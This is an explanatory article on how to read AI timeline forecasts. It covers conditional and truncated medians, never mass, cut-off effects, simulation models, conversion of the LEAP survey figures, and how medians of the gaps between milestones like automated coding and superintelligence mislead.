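# Conditional and truncated timeline forecasts for AI milestones

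## What a timeline forecast says

A timeline forecast gives probabilities for when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of capability, called a milestone. The milestone may be narrow, such as software that does all of a company's programming, or broad, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. Survey organisations gather these forecasts from researchers, small groups publish their own, and modellers generate them by simulation. Most people see the result as a single year, which often describes only part of what the forecaster believes.

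*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI specialists and of forecasters with strong track records, gives 2050 as the median expert's forecast for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. The 2050 forecast therefore excludes the roughly 20% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. If that chance were included, AGI would not reach a 50% probability of having arrived until after 2050.

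Other forecasts leave out a different set of futures. Three members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, now give dates that assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) states this assumption explicitly for the first time. It excludes any future in which governments intervene to slow development. The whole distribution is needed to see how either kind of condition changes a date.

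### One distribution and its summaries

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster divides 100% probability among the possible arrival dates of some milestone. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the probability is spread evenly within each period.

| Period | Probability of arrival in the period | Density (per year) | Cumulative probability at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
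| 2027–2028 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 2029–2030 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 4% | 50% |
| 2036–2045 | 20% | 2% | 70% |
| 2046–2085 | 20% | 0.5% | 90% |
| Never | 10% | | |

The density is the probability per unit of time. Four of the periods each have a 20% probability, but the last of these lasts forty years, so its density is a twentieth of the density in 2029–2030. Published charts usually plot the density as a curve, and the probability for a period is the area under that part of the curve, not its height.

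The cumulative probability, written F(t), is the chance that the milestone has arrived by date t. It is the sum of all the density up to t, so it never falls as t increases. Here F is 30% at the end of 2030.

A quantile is the earliest date at which F reaches a chosen probability. The 10% quantile (or 10th percentile) is the end of 2028, the 25% quantile is the middle of 2030, the 50% quantile, or median, is the end of 2035, and the 75% quantile is the end of 2055. This median is unconditional because it counts all the cases, including "never".

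The mode is the date at which the density peaks, in this case 2029 and 2030. The forecaster gives only a 30% chance that the milestone will have arrived by the end of 2030. "Most likely 2029 or 2030" and "even odds by the end of 2035" therefore describe the same belief. Newspapers have confused modes with medians, as the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

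That leaves the mean, the average arrival date with each date weighted by its probability. For the 90% of cases in which the milestone arrives, take the midpoint of each period, in years from the start of 2027:

(10 × 1 + 20 × 3 + 20 × 6.5 + 20 × 14 + 20 × 39) / 90 = 14 years

So the mean for those cases is the beginning of 2041. Their median is in the autumn of 2034, more than six years earlier. This is a conditional median because it leaves out "never". Most of the gap between the mean and the median comes from the final forty-year period, which has 20 of the 90 points but contributes over 60% of the sum.

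### Why the tail lies on the right

Real forecasts are lopsided in the same way, often more so. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post that introduced the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress, Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance of fully automated coding at an AI company by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His median is five years after his 10th percentile, and his 90th percentile is more than fifty years after his median. He has since moved his dates earlier.

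Timeline forecasts tend to have a long right tail, partly because a milestone that has not arrived yet cannot arrive in the past, while there is no limit on how late it can arrive. A less obvious reason is that waiting time is distance divided by speed. If a milestone is eight years off at the expected pace of progress, it is four years off at double the pace and sixteen at half. A forecaster who considers doubling and halving equally likely will therefore produce a distribution of dates that stretches further to the right.

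Progress may also slow over time. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a small model from a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and yearly growth then falls gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. Human research labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. A simulation that doesn't reach the milestone during the fast years progresses towards it more slowly afterwards. The AI Futures Project pointed to this slowdown in reply to a reader, and concluded that evidence that the milestone is further away can leave a forecaster less certain of its date, because the same uncertainty now spreads over more calendar years.

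The forecaster may also have misunderstood the problem. Lifland's simulation had its 90th percentile at 2062, but he moved it to 2085 as part of an adjustment for things the model might have missed.

### Futures in which the milestone never arrives

The last row of the table is the never mass, the probability that the milestone is not reached at any date, perhaps because it is impossible or because something ends the work for good. It holds F down permanently. With a never mass n, F(t) levels off at 1 − n, and

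F(t) = (1 − n) × G(t)

where G(t) is the cumulative probability among the futures in which the milestone does arrive. The unconditional median is then the date at which G reaches 0.5 / (1 − n). With n at 10% that is the date by which 55.6% of the arriving futures have arrived, the end of 2035. Raise n to 40%, leave the arriving futures exactly as they were relative to each other, and G has to reach 83.3%, which happens at the end of 2055. The forecaster has changed nothing about how fast AI will progress in the futures where it gets there, and the median has moved by twenty years.

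If n exceeds 50%, F never reaches 50%, so the forecast has no median date. Other quantiles can be missing for the same reason. The made-up forecast has no 95th percentile because F levels off at 90%.

The mean is far more sensitive to never mass than the median is. Any never mass above zero makes the mean wait infinite, because it gives some weight to an infinite wait. Replacing "never" with a very distant date makes the mean finite but can still leave it very large. If the 10% in the last row stood for arrival in ten thousand years, the mean wait would be about 1,013 years, while the median would still be the end of 2035. This is a good reason to publish quantiles rather than means.

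Forecasters seldom state separately the probability that a milestone never arrives. The AI Futures Project reported that in December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, put 6% on there still being no AGI in 2050. His probability that AGI never arrives was therefore at most 6%, since that figure also covers arrival after 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's missing 20% is ambiguous in the same way.

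Never mass can also result from a definition. In METR's model, the share of AI research and development that AI carries out approaches 100% but never reaches it, an assumption METR chose to be conservative. The model therefore has a median date for 99% automation but a never mass of 100% for full automation. In the AI Futures Project's model, the corresponding curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so full automation is possible. In its note, METR calls the 105% figure "somewhat arbitrary", but the milestone can have a date only if the ceiling is above 100%.

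### Judgement and simulation

A person can produce a distribution like these by weighing the evidence and writing down probabilities, as survey panels do. A modeller can instead write equations for how AI progresses, run them many times with varied inputs and count the results, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

METR's model is small enough to follow from start to finish. It has eight parameters, and its core is two equations:

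S′(t) = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f(t) = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software, S′ is its rate of growth, L is human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI does. As f rises, human researchers concentrate on the remaining 1 − f of tasks, so research speeds up and S grows faster. The second equation calculates f from the product of computing power and software efficiency, using σ, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. E is the level of that product at which AI does half the tasks. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, β sets how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and v sets how quickly automation rises as AI improves.

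Each run starts by drawing a value for each parameter from a range. For instance, the share of tasks already automated in January 2026 is between 25% and 50%, and β is between 0.3 and 1, with values near the peak of each range more likely than values at its edges. The computer then runs the equations forward in time and records the date when f passes 99%. After many runs with fresh draws, F for a given date is the fraction of runs in which f has passed 99% by then, and the median is the date by which half of the runs have passed it. METR's median is in 2032 (the note gives both "mid-2032" and "late 2032").

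Simulation moves the judgement into the model's inputs. Thomas Kwa, who built the model in about fifteen hours, describes its ranges as educated guesses, and the AI Futures Project concedes that many of the inputs to its own much larger model come from intuition. Simulation does keep track of how the dates relate to each other, because each run is one complete possible future with a date for every milestone. A survey respondent who gives only a median for each of two milestones leaves that information out.

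The AI Futures Project publishes its model's output alongside what it calls all-things-considered forecasts, in which each author adjusts that output by hand. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032. His median for AI that matches top experts in nearly everything was about a year and a half earlier than the simulation's, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the distribution on both sides. Lifland and colleagues report that Brendan Halstead's simulation gave a 70% probability of automated coding by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% in August 2026 because he found it too confident. A quoted "AI Futures" date may be the model's output or an adjusted forecast, and the two can differ by more than a year for the same author and milestone.

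### The median run and the run at the medians

A model can also produce a date without random draws, by running once with every input set to its median. The AI Futures Project lists this date separately as the "arrival date with median parameters" and warns that it sometimes differs significantly from the median of the simulations.

If only one input is uncertain, and raising it always moves the date in the same direction, a run with that input at its median gives the median date. With several uncertain inputs, the two dates can differ. Suppose a milestone requires solutions to two unrelated problems, and the table above gives the forecast for each. Setting both to their medians puts the milestone at the end of 2035, but the chance that both solutions exist by then is only 50% × 50% = 25%. That chance reaches 50% when each solution has about a 71% chance of existing, which happens in the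 first half of 2047. If either solution would be enough, the median is the end of 2030, while the run with median inputs still gives the end of 2035.

A single run with median inputs can also hide a different kind of outcome. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI that gets better at choosing experiments may or may not speed up its own improvement without any extra computing power. With median inputs it does not, and each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter.

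The gap between the two figures depends on how strongly the inputs affect the date. According to METR, one parameter of the AI Futures Model could by itself shift automated coding from 2028 to 2049. This parameter controls whether successive doublings in the length of task that AI can handle get easier. Kwa's smaller model is less sensitive, since fixing β at 0.9, near the top of its range, and drawing the other inputs as before moves the median only to about 2034.

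### The milestones

Four milestones from the AI Futures Project recur in what follows.

- Automated Coder (AC): AI that can fully automate an AI company's coding work.
- Superhuman Coder (SC): the coding milestone of the *AI 2027* forecasts, similar to AC but somewhat stronger.
- TED-AI (top-human-expert-dominating AI): AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

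The working test for AC is whether a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI could pass this test while people were still useful for some of the work. SC requires AI to match the output a company would have if every coder were as good as its best one, worked thirty times faster, and existed in thirty copies.

The group has also changed its headline milestone, from SC in April 2025 to AC that December. Its newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), leads with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace a company's human researchers as well as its coders. All the authors now think it will more likely than not arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly,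 There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also calls AI at this level "superintelligence", though it is well short of what the AI Futures Project means by ASI.

These differences matter for a single date, but they matter more for the time between two dates. Anything that qualifies as ASI also qualifies as TED-AI, so the gap from TED-AI to ASI cannot be negative. Other pairs have no fixed order. AGI, as defined in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile for no more than five times the cost of human labour. TED-AI has to match the very best experts, but with a much looser limit on cost. Either could arrive first, so the gap from one to the other could be negative. Even a small change of definition can change a gap. Counting from SC instead of AC shortens the measured time to ASI in every future where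 the two coding milestones fall on different dates, even though AI progresses at the same speed.

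## Cutting a distribution off at a fixed year

A survey may ask only about this century, a chart may end at 2050, and a simulation runs for a set number of years. The last year a forecast covers is its cut-off year, T. Some probability nearly always lies after T, and the published median depends on how the forecaster treats that probability.

### Dropping, marking or moving the later cases

In the earlier invented forecast, whose median was the end of 2035, F is 70% at a cut-off of the end of 2045. The other 30% consists of arrivals between 2046 and 2085 (20%) and "never" (10%).

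Truncation drops the 30% and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.7 so that they sum to 100%. Censoring keeps the 30% but records only that it falls after 2045, so it doesn't distinguish an arrival in 2046 from "never". Capping records the whole 30% as if the milestone arrived at the cutoff, which here is the last day of 2045.

| | Full forecast | Truncated | Censored | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
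| 2027–2028 | 10% | 14.3% | 10% | 10% |
| 2029–2030 | 20% | 28.6% | 20% | 20% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 28.6% | 20% | 20% |
| 2036–2045 | 20% | 28.6% | 20% | 50% |
| Later or never | 30% | | 30%, undated | |
| Median | end of 2035 | spring 2032 | end of 2035 | end of 2035 |
| Mean wait from the start of 2027 | infinite | 6.9 years | unknown | 10.5 years |

Censoring and capping leave the median unchanged when F(T) is at least 50%, because finding the median requires knowing only that the late cases fall after it, not how long after. If the cut-off is the end of 2030 and F is only 30% there, the censored forecast gives only a lower limit for the median, the end of 2030. The capped forecast has a median at the end of 2030, but this is just the cut-off, and a reader shown only the number could easily mistake it for the median of the original forecast.

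The mean depends on every date, so capping lowers it whenever any probability lies beyond the cut-off. Even with "never" left out, capping at 2045 shortens the mean wait from 14 years to 9.6. Moving the cap from 2045 to 2085 raises the mean wait in the last column from 10.5 years to 18.5, although the forecaster's beliefs have not changed.

Censored figures are common in published forecasts. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026), an essay on planning under uncertainty about AI, gives the 10th percentile of Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI as 2027 and the 90th as "some point after 2050", which could mean 2051 or a much later date. One reader of the essay pointed out that Kokotajlo's 90th percentile for ASI was 2195. Ord also divides the TED-AI forecast by US presidential term: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Truncating this forecast by dropping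 the last 24% would raise the chance of TED-AI before January 2033 from 63% to 83%.

### From one median to the other

A milestone that has arrived by date t has also arrived by any later date. The chance that it arrives by t, given that it arrives by T, is therefore

F(t) / F(T), for any t up to T

The conditional median is the date when this ratio equals one half, so F equals F(T)/2, which is 35% in the example. F is 30% at the end of 2030 and then rises by 4 points a year, so it reaches 35% in the spring of 2032. Because F(T) cannot exceed 100%, F(T)/2 cannot exceed 50%, and because F never falls, the conditional median cannot be later than the unconditional one. Leaving out "never" is the same operation with the cut-off moved infinitely far away, where F(T) becomes 1 − n.

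Multiplying each conditional probability by F(T), the probability that the milestone arrives by the cut-off year T, gives the unconditional probability for the same date. The unconditional median is the date at which the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / F(T), which is 71.4% when F(T) is 70%. If F(T) is below 50%, the required figure exceeds 100%, so the unconditional median falls after the cut-off, and the truncated forecast contains no information about how long after.

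An older forecast shows how misleading a conditional median can be in that situation. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated when AGI might arrive from little more than how long people had been trying to build it and how much labour and computing power they had used. He put the chance of AGI by 2100 at about 20%. Epoch AI's summary of his work, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), puts the 10% quantile at about 2044 and lists the median only as later than 2100. Given arrival by 2100, the median would be the date at which F reaches 10%, half of 20%, so about 2044. That is earlier than the 2050 that the median expert gave the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 under practically the same condition. Davidson thought AGI this century only a quarter as likely as the experts do, but he looks more bullish than them if only the conditional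 medians are compared.

A conditional median is therefore of little use without F(T) beside it. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a short note on LessWrong, similarly recommends that in everyday talk about timelines, anyone who puts a non-negligible probability on AGI never arriving consider mentioning that probability alongside their timeline.

### Converting the LEAP forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is part of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists gave the probability of AGI before 2100 (strictly, the probability that most panellists will agree by then that AGI exists) and then forecast the year, assuming this happens. The experts' median answers were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, on that assumption, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50%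 by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Multiplying by 0.8 turns these into unconditional probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is the year the probability reaches 50%, which a straight line between the last two figures puts in 2057 or 2058. The density appears to fall over the period, from about 1.8% a year in the 2040s to under 0.6% a year after 2065, and fitting a smooth curve to allow for this would make 2057 the more likely of the two.

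| Probability of AGI | Date, given AGI before 2100 | Date, counting all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2039 | about 2042 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2057 or 2058 |
| 75% | 2065 | about 2091 |

The correction grows from about three years at the lower quartile to about 26 at the upper quartile. The 26-year figure assumes that probability is spread evenly between 2065 and 2100, and it would be smaller if most of that probability fell early in the period. The 90th percentile has no date this century.

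Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave corresponding answers of 80% and 2047, which implies a 40% chance by 2047. If their upper quartile is as far from their median as the experts' is, their unconditional median is 2054 or 2055.

The median expert in the survey gave even odds that, by the end of 2030, AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The institute reports this date without the condition "if it happens", which it attaches to other medians in the survey, so this date needs no conversion.

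The converted AGI dates are approximate for a reason that better interpolation would not fix. "The median expert" is not a person. The 80% is the middle answer to one question and 2050 is the middle answer to another, and different people may have given them. Three invented experts show what can go wrong:

| | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
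| Expert B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Expert C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, as it does for LEAP, but these experts' actual median for 2050 is 20%. If B and C swapped their answers to the second question, the median would be 40% and the conversion would be exact. It is exact whenever the experts who are more confident of AGI this century also expect it sooner. That seems likely, but we can't confirm it from the medians alone, and the converted figure could be too high or too low.

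The experts disagree too much for this problem to be minor. In the panel's working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. If the individual answers are available, it is better to multiply person by person and then take the median. Pooling the experts' whole distributions would give yet another date.

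### When the cut-off matters

Truncation lowers the target from 50% to F(T)/2, a drop of half the excluded probability. Dividing the drop by the density around the median, f, turns it into years:

shift ≈ (1 − F(T)) / (2 × f)

Excluding the same amount of probability moves the median much more when a forecast is thinly spread. For LEAP, the excluded probability is 20% and the density between 2050 and 2065 is 1.33% a year, so the median moves by 7.5 years. The excluded share of Kokotajlo's forecast is slightly larger, at 24%, but he puts 35% on a single four-year term, or nearly 9% a year, so his median moves by only about 1.4 years.

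The other influence is how quickly the probability beyond the cut-off shrinks as the cut-off moves later. Suppose two forecasters both have a median ten years away. The first has a thin-tailed distribution in which the probability that the milestone has still not arrived halves every ten years, so F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/10), with t in years from now. The second has a heavy-tailed distribution, F(t) = t / (t + 10). Their cumulative probabilities differ by only a few points throughout the next ten years, but the first forecaster gives a 0.1% chance that the wait exceeds a century and the second gives 9%.

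| Cut-off (years from now) | Thin tail: F(T) | Thin tail: conditional median | Heavy tail: F(T) | Heavy tail: conditional median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 4.2 years | 50% | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 75% | 6.8 years | 67% | 5.0 years |
| 50 | 97% | 9.6 years | 83% | 7.1 years |
| 100 | 99.9% | 10.0 years | 91% | 8.3 years |

A cut-off ten years out more than halves the apparent wait for both forecasters. The conditional median comes within six months of the true median only when the cut-off is about 48 years away for the first forecaster and 380 years away for the second.

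Actual AI forecasts tend to look more like the second. Ord puts his median at 2038, twelve years after he wrote, with an 80% interval that runs from 3 years to 100. His milestone is AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives a 1 in 5 chance of it within five years, which leaves 30% for the seven years before his median, or a little over 4% a year. Even cutting his forecast off after a century would bring the median forward by more than a year.

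### When the milestone has not arrived yet

Time cuts a forecast at the other end. Each year that passes without the milestone removes some of the early cases, and the forecaster has to rescale what is left. If nothing has arrived by date s, the chance of arrival by a later date t becomes

(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The new median is the date at which the original F reaches (1 + F(s))/2. This value is at least 50%, so this cut can only move the median later.

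A constant yearly chance gives the cleanest case. The thin-tailed forecaster above expects a 6.7% chance of arrival in every year, provided that it has not happened already. At the start of 2027 the median is the start of 2037. Suppose five years go by with no arrival. The chance of waiting another u years is then

2^(−(5 + u)/10) / 2^(−5/10) = 2^(−u/10)

which is what it was for a wait of u years in 2027. The median is still ten years away, so it is now the start of 2042. The forecaster has not changed their mind about anything, and would give the same 6.7% for next year as they did at the beginning. Even so, someone comparing the two published dates would report that the forecast had slipped by five years.

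Other distributions recede at other speeds. For each year that passes, the median moves by

f(s) / (2 × f(m)) years

where f(s) is the original density at the present date and f(m) is the original density at the current median. With a constant yearly chance, the density now is always twice the density at the median, so the median moves a year per year. Someone who spreads 100% evenly over the next twenty years has the same density everywhere, and their median recedes by half a year per year. For the heavy-tailed forecaster the ratio is four, and the median recedes by two years per year. After five years without arrival, this forecaster's median is fifteen years away.

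The heavy tail has a natural interpretation, which is the basis of Davidson's method. He treats each year as a trial with a constant chance of producing AGI, but assumes nobody knows what that chance is. Each year without AGI is therefore some evidence that the chance is low. The estimate falls less if the forecaster held it more firmly to begin with. Davidson expresses this firmness as a number of "virtual successes", as if the forecaster had already seen the technology succeed that many times. In Epoch AI's example, the initial chance is 1 in 100 a year. After a hundred failures, it falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. With one virtual success and an initial chance of 1 in X, AGI has about a 50% chance of arriving within the first X years. The heavy-tailed forecast above is a smoothed version of this with X equal to ten.

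Davidson starts the count in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field. In one version of his calculation, the initial chance of AGI is 1 in 300 a year, with one virtual success. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, which lower it to 1 in 364. That gives about a 4% chance of AGI over the sixteen years to the end of 2036. Calculated from 1956, the same assumptions give 21% by 2036, but nearly 18 points of that belong to years that have already passed without AGI. His central estimate is 8%, because he also counts trials by research labour and computing power, which accumulate faster than calendar years. He concludes that the failures so far are only weak evidence against AGI by 2036. The small drop from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364 supports this conclusion and shows that the low forecast comes almost entirely from the starting figure.

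Waiting also raises the never mass, because "never" is the only outcome that waiting can't rule out. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes*, a probability puzzle, uses a desk with eight drawers and an 80% chance that a document is in one of them. After n empty drawers, the chance of finding it at all is (8 − n)/(10 − n), which falls to 67% after four drawers and 33% after seven. But the chance that the next drawer holds the document rises from 10% at the start to 33% at the last drawer. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) calls this combination psychologically counterintuitive. *Hope Function*, a LessWrong post about the study, points out that a number of forecasting problems have the same structure.

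The LEAP figures also start from 80%. If 2050 passes without AGI and nobody learns anything else, the converted forecast gives a 67% chance of AGI before 2100. If 2065 also passes without AGI, the chance falls to 50%. A question that kept the condition that AGI arrives before 2100 would not show this decline, because its median would fall before 2100 however late the panel answered. In 2065, that conditional median would be about 2082, while the median across all cases would be the end of the century.

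In practice forecasters learn other things while they wait, so changes in their medians reflect both that news and the fact that the milestone has not arrived yet. The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's medians for AGI. His median was 2028 in February 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, a move of about two and a half years in eleven months. If he had given AGI a constant yearly chance, the months without AGI would explain eleven months of that move. They would explain less if, as seems likely, he had put little probability on 2025. Most of the move was a change of view, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

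A median that doesn't change is harder to interpret. Kokotajlo's was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025, though the remaining wait fell from about four and a half years to two and a half. If he had assumed a constant yearly chance, the median would have moved back two years, so keeping it at 2027 would have required evidence for an earlier date. But it would have barely moved, even without new evidence, if he had put nearly all of his probability on 2026 and later. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how much probability he put on 2023 and 2024, which a median doesn't show.

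## The time between two milestones

Some forecasts concern the time between two milestones rather than the date of either. If superintelligence follows automated coding within a year, governments have far less time to respond than if it takes twenty years. If A is the date of the earlier milestone and B is the date of the later one, the gap is G = B − A, with both dates taken from the same possible future.

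Someone who gives a single number for the gap could mean any of five things:

- the median gap, counting every future in which A arrives
- the difference of medians, which is the median of B minus the median of A
- the median gap given B by year T, counting only the futures in which the later milestone arrives by then
- the median gap given A by year T, counting every future in which the earlier milestone arrives by then, however late B is
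- the median gap given A in one particular year

If A arrives but B never does, the gap is infinite. If A never arrives, there is no gap to count.

### Five answers from one forecast

Suppose milestone A arrives in 2028 (40% chance), 2034 (30%) or 2044 (30%). The gap between A and B is 1 year (40%), 5 years (20%) or 20 years (40%), and these chances are the same whenever A arrives. Pairing each date with each gap gives nine possible futures. Each cell below shows the date of B and the probability of that future, found by multiplying the two chances.

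| | Gap of 1 year | Gap of 5 years | Gap of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in 2028 | 2029 (16%) | 2033 (8%) | 2048 (16%) |
| A in 2034 | 2035 (12%) | 2039 (6%) | 2054 (12%) |
| A in 2044 | 2045 (12%) | 2049 (6%) | 2064 (12%) |

The gap is one year in 40% of futures and at most five years in 60%, so the median gap is 5 years. B happens by 2039 in 42% of futures and by 2045 in 54%, so its median is 2045. The median of A is 2034, so the difference between the medians is 11 years.

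No future in the table has an 11-year gap. B falls in 2045 only if A is 2044 and the gap is one year, so subtracting the medians combines dates from different futures. Subtracting the mean dates, 2044.0 for B and 2034.6 for A, gives 9.4 years, which is exactly the mean gap. This works for any two milestones with finite mean dates, but there is no such rule for medians. Adding medians doesn't work either. A's median date of 2034 plus the median gap of 5 years is 2039, but B has only a 42% chance of arriving by then.

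Dropping every future in which B comes after 2050 removes two cells, both with 20-year gaps, and leaves 76% of the probability. One-year gaps account for 40 of those 76 points, or 53%, so the median gap drops to 1 year. The mean drops from 9.4 years to about 6.1.

| Quantity | Years |
|---|---|
| Median gap | 5 |
| Difference of medians | 11 |
| Median gap given B by 2050 | 1 |
| Median gap given A by 2050 | 5 |
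| Median gap given A in 2034 | 5 |

Conditioning on A arriving by 2050 changes nothing, because A arrives by then in every future. Conditioning on A arriving by 2040 would remove 30% of the futures but leave the median gap at 5 years, because the gap has the same distribution in every row.

Published charts often show each milestone separately. If a forecaster truncates each distribution separately at 2050, the median of A stays at 2034 and the median of B becomes 2039. The 5-year difference matches the true median gap by coincidence. If the forecaster instead takes both medians from the 76% of futures that remain after truncation, they are 2028 and 2039, again 11 years apart, although the median gap in those futures is 1 year.

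### Why a cut-off removes long gaps

A gap of g years fits before the cut-off only if A arrives by T − g. When the gap is independent of A, truncation therefore multiplies the probability of each gap by the chance that A comes early enough, and then rescales:

P(G = g, given B by T) = P(G = g) × F_A(T − g) / F_B(T)

F_A and F_B are the cumulative probabilities of milestones A and B. With a cut-off of 2050, one-year and five-year gaps keep all their probability, because A is certain to arrive by 2045. A 20-year gap keeps only 40% of its probability, because it has to start by 2030 and A has a 40% chance of arriving by then. Longer gaps have to start earlier, so they never keep a larger share of their probability than shorter ones. Truncation therefore can't lengthen the median gap if the gap is independent of when A arrives.

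| Cut-off for B | Futures kept | Median gap | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 42% | 1 year | 2.3 years |
| 2045 | 54% | 1 year | 2.0 years |
| 2050 | 76% | 1 year | 6.1 years |
| 2055 | 88% | 5 years | 8.0 years |
| 2065 | 100% | 5 years | 9.4 years |

The median gap returns to its true value once the cut-off keeps more than 80% of the futures. The mean gap is still too short when 88% are kept, because all the missing futures have 20-year gaps. A later cut-off can also shorten the mean slightly. For example, moving the cut-off from 2040 to 2045 adds futures in which A arrives in 2044 and the gap is one year, but none with long gaps.

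The later A arrives, the shorter the gap must be to fit before the 2050 cut-off. The gap can last up to 22 years if A arrives in 2028, 16 years if it arrives in 2034, and only 6 years if it arrives in 2044. Among the futures that remain after the cut-off, the mean gap is 9.4 years when A arrives in 2028 and 2.3 years when it arrives in 2034 or 2044. An analyst who looked only at these futures would conclude that a late first milestone makes the second follow sooner, even though the full forecast contains no such connection.

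### Gaps that depend on the date of A

In real forecasts, the gap may well depend on when the first milestone arrives. Whatever makes AI progress fast before A might keep it fast afterwards, so an early A would be followed by a short gap. An early A could also be followed by a long gap, if A came early only because it was easy to reach. Here are two more invented forecasts, one for each case. Both have the same probabilities as before for A's arrival date alone and for the gap's length alone.

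| | Early A, short gap: 1 year | 5 years | 20 years | Early A, long gap: 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in 2028 | 28% | 8% | 4% | 8% | 8% | 24% |
| A in 2034 | 9% | 7% | 14% | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| A in 2044 | 3% | 5% | 22% | 20% | 6% | 4% |

The median gap is 5 years in all three forecasts because the gap has the same distribution in each. The other four quantities vary, even though the separate distributions of A and G are also the same across the forecasts.

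| | Independent | Early A, short gap | Early A, long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Difference of medians | 11 years | 5 years | 11 years |
| Futures with B by 2050 | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Median gap given B by 2050 | 1 year | 1 year | 5 years |
| Median gap given A by 2030 | 5 years | 1 year | 20 years |
| Median gap given A in 2044 | 5 years | 20 years | 1 year |

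Sorting by the date of A, rather than B, shows whether the gap depends on when A arrives. With a 2050 cut-off on B, the median gap is 1 year both when the gap is independent of A's date and when early arrivals of A have short gaps. The cut-off could also lengthen the median if short gaps occurred only when A arrived after 2050, because it would remove those and keep the long ones.

### Early coding and fast takeoff

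Forecasters call the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff". In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, run with Lifland's parameters, fast takeoffs and early coding milestones tend to occur together. The project measures takeoff speed by how long each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes compared with the one before, if AI improves only at choosing experiments. In the median case of the older *AI 2027* model, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. The doublings shorten at least that quickly in 17% of all the new simulations and in 35% of those that reach SC in 2027.

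This ratio strongly affects the gap. If the first doubling takes three months and each one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, ten doublings take just under ten months. With the new model's median ratio of 1.2, they take about six and a half years. Simulation results don't spread this far apart, because computing power keeps growing and speeds up the slow cases.

The two percentages also imply that a simulation with such rapid self-improvement is about 2.6 times as likely as the others to reach SC in 2027. A cut-off can't explain this, because the simulations are filtered by when they reach SC, not by when they reach superintelligence. The link reflects how the model was built and isn't an independent discovery about AI. Some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after SC, and the modellers also specified directly that AI's coding ability and its skill at choosing research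 tend to improve quickly together.

There are also reasons outside the model to expect a link. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) argue that most barriers that would stop AI from doing all AI research in 2027 would also stop it from reaching SC that year. If SC did arrive in 2027, most of those barriers would presumably be absent. The AI Futures Project's reply to a reader about slowing growth in computing power and labour also supports a link, because a company that reaches the coding milestone late starts takeoff when both are growing more slowly.

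Kokotajlo himself wrote in the December 2025 post that he wasn't sure the correlation was correct and wanted to think about it more. Part of him expects a late takeoff to be extremely fast, because so much computing power will have accumulated by then. He also expects the first methods that achieve takeoff to use that computing power inefficiently, which would leave plenty of room for quick improvement.

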